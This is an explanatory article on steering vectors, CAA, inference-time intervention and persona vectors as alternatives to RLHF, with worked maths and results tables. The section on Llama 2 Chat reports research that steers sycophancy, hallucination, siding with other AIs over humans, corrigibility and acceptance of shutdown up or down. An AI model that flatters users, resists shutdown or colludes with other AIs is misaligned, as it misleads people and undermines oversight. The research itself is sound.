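# Steering vectors and attribute-conditioned finetuning as alternatives to RLHF

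## What RLHF does and where the alternatives intervene

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model on those comparisons, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. It is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on web text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it after supervised finetuning and before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He writes that it mainly affects style and how well answers match "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

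Most of the proposed alternatives also try to control style. RLHF sets a default length and tone during training, and every user gets the same defaults, even one who wants shorter or funnier answers. Steering vectors and attribute-conditioned finetuning let someone change these settings after training. The two methods act at different points in the model, so understanding them first requires some background on how the model works.

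### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

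The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers call the model a policy.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step at layer $\ell$ as

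$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vectors a model computes along the way are its activations, and the running sum $h$ is the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that the name comes from each layer adding to its input instead of replacing it. It credits the term to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). After the last layer, another matrix converts $h$ into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

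*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out that components at different layers all communicate through this one stream. Anything added to it at layer 15 is still part of the sum that later layers read. A change at a single layer can therefore alter the model's behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations exist only while the model runs, and differ with every input.

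### Supervised finetuning and LoRA

After pretraining, a language model mostly just continues text. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and it produced George W. Bush's name followed by rambling text about executive orders, internet gambling law and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, gave only the name and the two terms of office.

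Supervised finetuning (SFT) supplies the question-and-answer format. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses, with the same loss as in the initial training except that the prompt's own tokens do not count:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss raises the probability of whatever response is in the data. It has no term that ranks one response above another or penalizes a response the model should avoid.

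Ordinary finetuning changes all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-8 LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers for it. LoRA works with any training objective, so developers can combine it with SFT or most of the preference methods below. It uses fewer computing resources than ordinary finetuning, which makes it a natural competitor to any method promoted for saving them.

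### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF starts from the SFT model. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. According to Lambert, it used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

For the comparisons, the model produces two answers to a prompt and an annotator picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$. They fit it under the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between the scores:

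$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts and the reward model scores them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most associated with classic RLHF, makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable and those of worse ones less so. It also clips each update, which keeps the model from changing too much in one step. The quantity to maximise is

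$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model, and the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the model being trained would collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

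This objective has an exact solution, even though PPO only works its way towards it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal model's probability for each response is the reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. To prove this, we negate the objective and divide it by $\beta$, which turns the problem into minimising the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the right-hand side above, minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, we only need to minimise the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are the same.

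Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a long one and a short one, equally likely under the SFT model, and the reward model scores the long one a point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the long answer rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and it appears 88% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the short answer almost never appears. If the SFT model had given the short answer a probability of zero, no reward could have raised it, because the optimal policy only reweights answers the SFT model can already produce.

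The example uses length because, as Lambert observes, RLHF tends to make models more verbose. He traces this to raters, who on average like longer and more complete answers, but adds that not every user shares this preference. The formula can't account for users who don't unless something in the prompt $x$ identifies them.

### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution round. Write $\rho^*(x, y)$ for the optimal model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. Solved for the reward, the solution then reads

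$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \rho^*(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, so that the ratio $\rho^*$ becomes $\rho_\theta$, and the loss for fitting a reward model becomes a loss for the language model itself. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

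$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss falls as the preferred answer's probability, measured relative to the reference model, rises compared with the rejected answer's. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. Training requires stored comparisons and two copies of the language model, but no separate reward model or text generation.

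Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert reports that several later studies put reinforcement learning ahead, though only by "a hair". One suspected reason is that DPO trains on answers written in advance, often by other models, while PPO scores what the current model writes. Developers of leading models still use DPO widely because it is much simpler.

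### The case against RLHF

The usual case against RLHF comes from *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the NVIDIA paper that introduced attribute-conditioned finetuning as an alternative. *SteerLM* criticizes RLHF for its complex training setup, its one-dimensional reward, and its implicit values, which users cannot control at run time. These criticisms should be considered separately because some are more valid today than others.

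The complexity was real. PPO involves four models at once: the one in training, the frozen reference, the reward model, and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, describe a toolkit built largely to make this bearable. Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with PPO on 96 GPUs took them 53.7 seconds a step, of which 35.8 went on generating responses. (The run raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a chat test marked here by GPT-4-Turbo, from 7.96 to 8.13.)

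DPO, however, had already removed most of the complexity of PPO. It appeared in May 2023, five months before *SteerLM*, which lists it among several attempts to simplify RLHF and judges that progress had been limited. But Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and NVIDIA's own Nemotron 4 340B all later used DPO or a variant. Being simpler than PPO is therefore a weak argument for a new method, which has to be compared with DPO instead.

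The objection to a single reward is stronger. A helpful but dull answer and a funny but careless one can receive the same score, with no record of why. Dong and colleagues give the example of a video game character who ought to be nasty. A model trained to maximise one overall reward cannot trade that reward for realism in this one setting. DPO has the same problem, since a stored comparison records which answer was preferred but not why.

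RLHF does allow some control at run time, because the reward $r(x, y)$ takes the prompt as an input. If annotators preferred short answers whenever the prompt asked for brevity, the reward model can learn that pattern, and the trained model will then shorten its answers on request. But the user can't set a number for length or humour that works the same way however the question is worded.

### Prompting, and three places to intervene

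The simplest alternative to the methods below is an instruction in the prompt, such as "answer in two lines" or "make it funny". It needs no training and no access to the model's internals, and Lambert calls it the default way for users to change a model's behaviour. Any other method should therefore be judged by what it adds to prompting. Prompts give only rough control over how strongly an instruction takes effect, and Lambert cites work in which finetuning on personality-specific data instilled a character trait more robustly than a prompt did. Prompting also relies on some of the methods discussed here, because a model follows such requests reliably only after SFT, and usually after RLHF or DPO as well.

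Activation steering leaves both prompt and weights alone and works on the residual stream. While the model generates, the software adds a vector $v$ at a chosen layer:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The steering vector $v$ represents a behaviour, and the steering strength $\alpha$ sets how much of it to add. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), a vector for humour would be the average difference in activations between humorous examples and plain ones. A positive $\alpha$ should make the answer funnier and a negative one more serious. Steering requires access to the activations, so customers of a commercial model can only use it if the company offers it.

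Attribute-conditioned SFT, the method used in *SteerLM*, intervenes in the training data. Before finetuning, developers put scores for attributes such as humour or verbosity in front of each response. Finetuning changes the weights once, and afterwards users control the attributes through text, for example by requesting a high score for humour and a low score for verbosity.

A preference-trained steering vector combines elements of RLHF and activation steering. Like RLHF, it is trained on comparisons, such as a short answer preferred to a long one. Methods such as bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) use these comparisons to find $v$ by gradient descent while keeping all the model's weights frozen.

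The methods also enter the pipeline at different stages. Dong and colleagues start from a base model and use attribute-conditioned SFT in place of RLHF. A steering vector needs a working model to act on. For a chat assistant, developers have usually already trained that model with SFT and then RLHF or DPO.

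## Computing a steering vector from contrasting examples

The term "steering vector" dates from *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, by Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), who used it more narrowly than researchers do now. They froze a small version of GPT-2 and used gradient descent to search for a vector that made the model produce one particular sentence. GPT-2 reproduced the test sentences exactly when they added the vectors at layer 6 or 7 of its 12 layers.

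The paper also included an experiment more relevant to controlling a chatbot, where a separate vector for every sentence is of little use. Subramani and colleagues averaged the steering vectors of 100 positive Yelp sentences, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added the difference to the vector of a new sentence. Multiplying the difference by 1.5 changed "The desserts were very bland" to "the desserts were very tasty", while multiplying it by 0.5 or 1.0 left the sentence unchanged. Later methods also use subtraction, but they compute the difference directly from the model's activations instead of searching for a vector for each sentence.

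### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why one fixed vector can make many different sentences more positive. As described in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023), it proposes that many concepts people can recognise correspond to directions in the residual stream. Under this hypothesis, how far an activation extends along a direction reflects how strongly the concept is present.

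*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version, which it credits to Park and colleagues. Take an attribute $m$ that a text either has or lacks, and let $u_m$ be its direction. For a vector $h$ that represents the context and a positive $\alpha$,

$$P(m = 1 \mid h + \alpha u_m) > P(m = 1 \mid h)$$

Moving along the direction makes the attribute more probable. The simplest case is one in which the log-odds of a behaviour are a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot h$. Steering then gives

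$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

The added term does not contain $h$. In this ideal case the same vector shifts every prompt by the same amount, and doubling the steering strength doubles the shift.

Real models only approximate this. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments as "overwhelmingly" supporting the hypothesis, but notes that models store many features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A direction estimated from a limited set of examples can therefore pick up other features that also differ between them. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, suspects that steering works on some inputs and not others because a single direction fits certain behaviours badly.

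### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAA, the standard way to find the direction. The method starts with a set of two-option questions about a behaviour. One question about corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option (A) is to consent and option (B) is to refuse. Each question yields two texts, one ending in the letter of the corrigible answer and the other in the remaining letter.

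The software runs both texts through the model and records the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the answer letter. It then subtracts one recording from the other and averages over all the questions:

$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,\, c_+,\, c_-) \in \mathcal{D}} \big[\, a_\ell(p, c_+) - a_\ell(p, c_-) \,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $p$ a question, $c_+$ the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, $c_-$ the other letter, and $a_\ell$ the activation at layer $\ell$. The two texts differ in a single token, so subtracting their activations removes most of what the question contributes. Each difference still includes the effect of the letter itself, A or B, but this effect averages out if the behaviour appears under A about as often as under B.

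Suppose that activations had three numbers and the dataset two questions:

| | Corrigible answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (1, 3, 5), ends in A | (−1, 1, 4), ends in B | (2, 2, 1) |
| Question 2 | (−1, 2, −2), ends in B | (1, −2, −2), ends in A | (−2, 4, 0) |

The average difference is $v = (0, 3, 0.5)$. The first number tracks the letter, and its differences cancel out. The second is higher for the corrigible answer both times, so its average difference is positive. The third mostly reflects the subject of the question, and its remaining 0.5 is noise that would tend to shrink with more questions.

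Suppose the model's activation at this layer is $(0.5, -1, 2)$ on a new request. Adding the vector with a steering strength of 1 gives $(0.5, 2, 2.5)$, and with a strength of −1 it gives $(0.5, -4, 1.5)$. If the rest of the model only halved the second number and used the result as the log-odds of "yes", the probability of "yes" would be 38% without steering, 73% at strength 1 and 12% at strength −1. In a real model, many more layers transform the sum, so nobody can calculate the effect from the vector this way.

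Panickssery and colleagues rescale the vectors for different behaviours to the same length, so that a strength of 1 is an equally large change for each. They then add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

Panickssery and colleagues suggest that vectors taken from the letters A and B affect ordinary prose because Llama 2 Chat typically justifies an answer once its letter appears in the text. After the letter of a sycophantic answer, one that tells users what they want to hear, it gives reasons for agreeing with the user.

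### A single pair, or no opposite at all

CAA extends activation addition, a method from earlier in 2023 that needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) padded the shorter prompt until both had the same number of tokens, then subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result to the activations at a chosen position in the user's prompt. Adding the love vector changed GPT-2 XL's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

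With a wedding vector added at its best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. The effect on toxicity was much smaller. In a later version of the paper, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3 8B. A single pair of prompts is quick to try, but every difference between the two ends up in the vector. Panickssery and colleagues found the method inconsistent across behaviours and prompts, and they use hundreds of pairs to average out this noise.

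Some behaviours have no natural opposite. A developer may have a collection of fantasy stories and no idea what an "anti-fantasy" story would be. Averaging the activations on the stories alone works badly because a model's activations are not centred on zero. Jorgensen and colleagues write each activation as

$$x_i = c_i f + b + n_i$$

where $f$ is the direction they want, $c_i$ its strength in that example, $b$ an offset common to all the model's activations, and $n_i$ noise. Averaging removes the noise but leaves $\bar{c} f + b$, and $b$ is large. Their remedy, mean-centring, is to subtract the average activation on a sample of general training text, which approximates $b$.

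Without mean-centring, the five words most similar to the fantasy, science fiction and sports vectors were the same, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". With it, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". Jorgensen and colleagues also tested vectors in GPT-J that were meant to trigger simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Mean-centring raised the average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15, though it did not help at every layer. CAA doesn't need mean-centring, since both halves of each pair contain the same offset.

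### Inference-time intervention

Activation addition and CAA change the whole residual stream at one layer. Each transformer layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each adding its own vector to the stream. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) wanted to change only the heads whose output distinguishes true answers from false ones.

They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with true and false answers to each. For every head they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that has to tell from the head's output whether an answer is true. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. Li and colleagues kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output $z$ of each one while the model generated its answer:

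$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\, s\, \theta$$

The direction $\theta$ runs from the average output on false answers to the average on true ones, as in CAA. The factor $s$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, so $\alpha$ is a number of standard deviations. The final value was $\alpha = 15$.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always answering "I have no comment". With 5% of the questions available for finding the directions, the method raised LLaMA 7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting worked examples in the prompt instead gave 49.5%, and combining the two gave 51.4%. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA finetuned to follow instructions, the method raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%, with half the questions used to find the directions and the other half to test them. The Alpaca figures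 are combined scores, although the abstract
 reports them as truthfulness.

In a separate comparison on LLaMA 7B, shifting only the selected heads gave 42.3%, while shifting every head gave 35.4%. Replacing the simple difference of averages with the direction the probe had learned lowered the result to 34.8%. Since all the shifts are constant, those within a layer add up to one fixed vector, which developers can store permanently in the model's bias terms. Inference-time intervention therefore amounts to adding a different steering vector at each affected layer.

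### Persona vectors

All these methods require someone to collect examples. Anthropic's persona vector method (2025) automates this, so a developer only has to name a trait. Several later papers reuse the procedure, which *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes in detail.

Given the name of a trait, such as "sarcastic", a language model writes a one-sentence description, a scoring guide and five pairs of instructions, each pair with one instruction to be sarcastic and one not to be. The model under study answers a set of questions under both kinds of instruction. A language model acting as judge then scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The software keeps answers written under the sarcastic instructions if they score at least 50, and answers written under the opposite instructions if they score at most 50. It averages the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, then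 averages the results within each group. The steering vector is the sarcastic group's average minus the other group's.

The final subtraction is the same as in CAA, but the activations come from whole answers instead of a single letter. Models do not always follow their instructions, so the filter keeps a refusal to be sarcastic from counting as an example of sarcasm. Automation has made large surveys possible. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) started from a list of 53 traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started from 240. The choice of model to write the instructions seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) compared several and found that larger ones brought only "incremental improvements" in steering Llama 3 8B.

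### Choosing the layer and the token position

Developers usually choose the layer by trying them all. Panickssery and colleagues steered at each layer in turn with strengths of 1 and −1 and kept the layer with the largest effect. This was layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat, and usually 14 or 15 in the 13B model. Activations in the early layers separated only by answer letter, but from about a third of the way through the model they separated into two groups by behaviour. A vector taken from layer 13 also worked at other layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model may already have used the information by then.

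*Persona Matters* (2026) skips the search for the best layer and steers at about half the model's depth for every trait, because middle layers have worked best before. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) does search, but accepts a layer only if the steered text scores at least 50 out of 100 for coherence, because strong steering can make text incoherent.

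The best layer to steer varies between inputs. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) applied CAA to 13 sets of multiple-choice questions and measured how fast the log-odds of the desired answer rose with the steering strength. In the ideal linear case above, this slope would be $w \cdot v$ for every input. Choosing the best layer for each question, instead of one layer for all of them, raised the average slope by 55% on Llama 2 7B Chat and by 86% on Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. These gains are an upper limit because they assume that the best layer for each question is known. A small network trained to predict the layer from the prompt still did better than a fixed layer.

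Researchers have paid less attention to the position at which they record the activations, though it may matter just as much. The common choice is the last token, because attention has by then brought in information from all the text before it, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains. The alternative is to average over many tokens. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The goals were to make the model mention a given subject, adopt a style, refuse requests or give nonsensical answers. A response counted as a success if it showed the behaviour and remained readable.

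| Text the model processed | Last token only | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best vectors came from activations just before the model began its answer. Answers full of emojis, with no instruction before them, gave poor vectors for producing emojis. Ye and colleagues conclude that activations are more useful when the model is about to produce the behaviour than when the text already shows it. They note that the persona vectors paper reached a different conclusion for a few traits.

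CAA is probably closer to the successful case in the top row than to the 0.248 case, which used the last token of an answer. CAA also uses the last token of a text containing an answer, but that text ends at a letter the model has yet to justify, whereas the answers in this experiment were complete responses.

### What CAA changed in Llama 2 Chat

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained with RLHF. These 2023 results remain the usual reference point, although the models are now several generations old. Each vector came from 290 to 1,000 pairs, and each test used 50 further questions. The multiple-choice score is the average probability the model gave to the letter matching the behaviour. In the open-ended test, GPT-4 rated the model's written answers from 0 to 10. The table gives the scores of the 7B model,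 steered at layer 13 with strengths of −1, 0 and 1.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice (0 to 1): −1 / 0 / +1 | Open-ended (0 to 10): −1 / 0 / +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs over humans | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
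| Accepting shutdown | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

The paper calls the behaviour in the fifth row "survival instinct", although a high score means that the model accepts being switched off.

Every score is higher at +1 than at −1, and some of the changes are large. The probability of the corrigible answer rises from 0.20 to 0.91. The 13B model shows the same pattern with mostly smaller changes, such as 0.45 to 0.83 for corrigibility. But the paper's claim that CAA can "consistently steer" all the behaviours is too strong, because adding the sycophancy vector made the sycophantic letter less probable than it was without steering in both the 7B and 13B models. In the 13B model, its probability fell from 0.63 to 0.60. The layer sweep used the same held-out questions as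 the test, which slightly favours the method.

The effects are harder to see in open-ended answers, which matter more for a chatbot. Refusal hardly changed, and sycophancy doubled but reached only 1.26 out of 10. Stronger steering can produce striking examples, such as the model at strength 2 telling a user who proposed eating only dessert, "I think that's a great idea!" Panickssery and colleagues used smaller strengths in their tests because larger ones made the text worse.

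Newer results are also modest. In *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied CAA to Llama 3 8B Instruct with 50 pairs per behaviour. GPT-4o-mini judged how many of 50 open-ended answers showed the behaviour. Steering raised sycophancy from 2% to 20%, hallucination from 2% to 10%, preference for immediate rewards from 24% to 34%, and acceptance of shutdown from 72% to 78%. Corrigibility fell from 88% to 86%, a difference of one answer.

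Part of the weakness came from the vectors. Wang and colleagues broke them down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits an activation into features people can often label. On average, a vector contained about 8 features relevant to the behaviour and 104 unrelated ones, such as numbers or expressions of gratitude. They subtracted the unrelated features and added relevant ones that the 50 pairs had missed. Sycophancy then rose to 34% and corrigibility to 98%. For sycophancy, a refined vector from 10 pairs matched an ordinary CAA vector computed from 1,000 pairs.

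## Why a steering vector works on some inputs and not others

The scores for Llama 2 Chat above are averages over 50 questions. An average can rise even when the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on many questions, so a developer can't use it to predict how steering will affect the next request. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to examine the effect on each question separately.

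### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat with 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them about a chatbot's personality and opinions. For each question, they steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the log-odds of the answer that shows the target behaviour, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the line's slope steerability.

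The slopes varied widely within every set, though in the ideal linear case they would be the same for every question. Some were negative, and on those questions a vector for corrigibility, for example, makes the corrigible answer less likely. In several sets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. Corrigibility was one of the easier behaviours to steer, with most slopes close to a high median. For the preference for immediate rewards, the slopes formed two separate clusters, which may be why adding this vector barely changed the average multiple-choice score in the earlier CAA tests.

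Part of the variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues put the desired answer under A as often as under B, but the vector's effect still depended on the letter. The corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, while a vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when the matching answer was A. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, the effect also depended on which word matched the behaviour. In many datasets, these biases left most of the variation unexplained.

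Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues suggest that the examples of these behaviours may have been too few or too poor, that the model may not represent the behaviours linearly, or that it may represent as several behaviours what people regard as one. The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between their average slopes. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, although this is based on only two models.

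They also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. They computed each vector from plain questions, then added instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a chatbot). Behaviours that were easy to steer on plain questions were usually still easy to steer with the added instructions (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the average effect was weaker. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both. This is a problem for developers, who often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

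In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the CAA experiment on 36 sets from the same collection, using Llama 2 7B Chat, 250 pairs per vector and 500 test questions per set. Steering lowered the log-odds of the desired answer on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. In the six most steerable sets, the log-odds rose by an average of 2.1 to 3.2, depending on the method used to build the vector. This is equivalent to multiplying the odds by roughly 8 to 23. In the six least steerable sets, steering lowered the log-odds on about half the questions.

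These counts include reversals too small to change an answer. Both studies also used only multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often steering would visibly backfire in an ordinary conversation.

### Agreement and separation

Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations used to compute the vector. CAA averages the differences between these activations. The average represents all of the differences well if they point in similar directions, but may represent none of them if they are scattered.

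In the small example below, each activation has two numbers. Both sets contain four questions, and every difference $d_i$ has the same length, $\sqrt{10}$ or about 3.16. Suppose the log-odds of the desired answer to each question rise in proportion to how far steering moves the activation along that question's $d_i$. The dot product $v \cdot d_i$ then measures the effect of adding $v$.

| | Coherent set: difference | Effect of steering | Scattered set: difference | Effect of steering |
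|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (3, 1) | +9 | (3, 1) | +1.5 |
| Question 2 | (3, −1) | +9 | (1, 3) | +0.5 |
| Question 3 | (3, 1) | +9 | (1, −3) | +0.5 |
| Question 4 | (3, −1) | +9 | (−3, −1) | −1.5 |
| Average | $v$ = (3, 0) | +9 | $v$ = (0.5, 0) | +0.25 |

In the scattered set, most of the differences cancel out. The remaining vector is short, helps three questions a little and pushes the fourth the wrong way. Raising the steering strength makes that reversal larger too. The average effect is still positive, and in this simple model it always will be, because

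$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i v \cdot d_i = v \cdot v = \|v\|^2$$

A positive average is therefore compatible with any number of reversals short of all of them.

Braun and colleagues measured agreement as the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average is 0.95 in the coherent set and 0.16 in the scattered one. Among the 36 real datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

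Braun's thesis, which extends this work, gives a related measure, the average length of the differences divided by the length of the steering vector. This ratio can't fall below 1, and it grows as more of the differences cancel. It is 1.05 for the coherent set in the example and 6.3 for the scattered one. In Llama 2 it was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. The lengths of the differences varied by a similar proportion in datasets that were easy and hard to steer, so Braun attributes the unreliability to the directions of the differences.

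The other predictor is how well the activations for the two answers separate along the steering direction. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups on that line, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ their standard deviations, the separation is

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Suppose the activations for the undesired answers lie at −1, 0, 0 and 1 along the line in both example sets. Adding the differences puts the desired answers at 2, 3, 3 and 4 in the coherent set, and at 2, 1, 1 and −2 in the scattered set. The separation is 4.2 in the coherent set and only 0.43 in the scattered set, where the two groups overlap. Real datasets with well-separated groups were also easier to steer.

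Braun also trained classifiers to find other directions that separate the groups. Even for the hardest behaviours, the groups had little or no overlap along these directions. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because Braun measured the overlap on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. Activations in this model have 4,096 dimensions, and with that many, a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, however they are labelled.

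Developers can compute both predictors from their training pairs before steering. It is less clear what to do about a bad result. Collecting more pairs makes the average more stable, and about 150 were enough for most of the datasets, but when the differences are scattered, even a stable average works for only some of the questions.

Changing the prompts used to build the vectors did not help much either. Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no kind of prompt was clearly better than the others. The vectors worked well or badly on roughly the same datasets, but differed much more in which individual questions they worked on.

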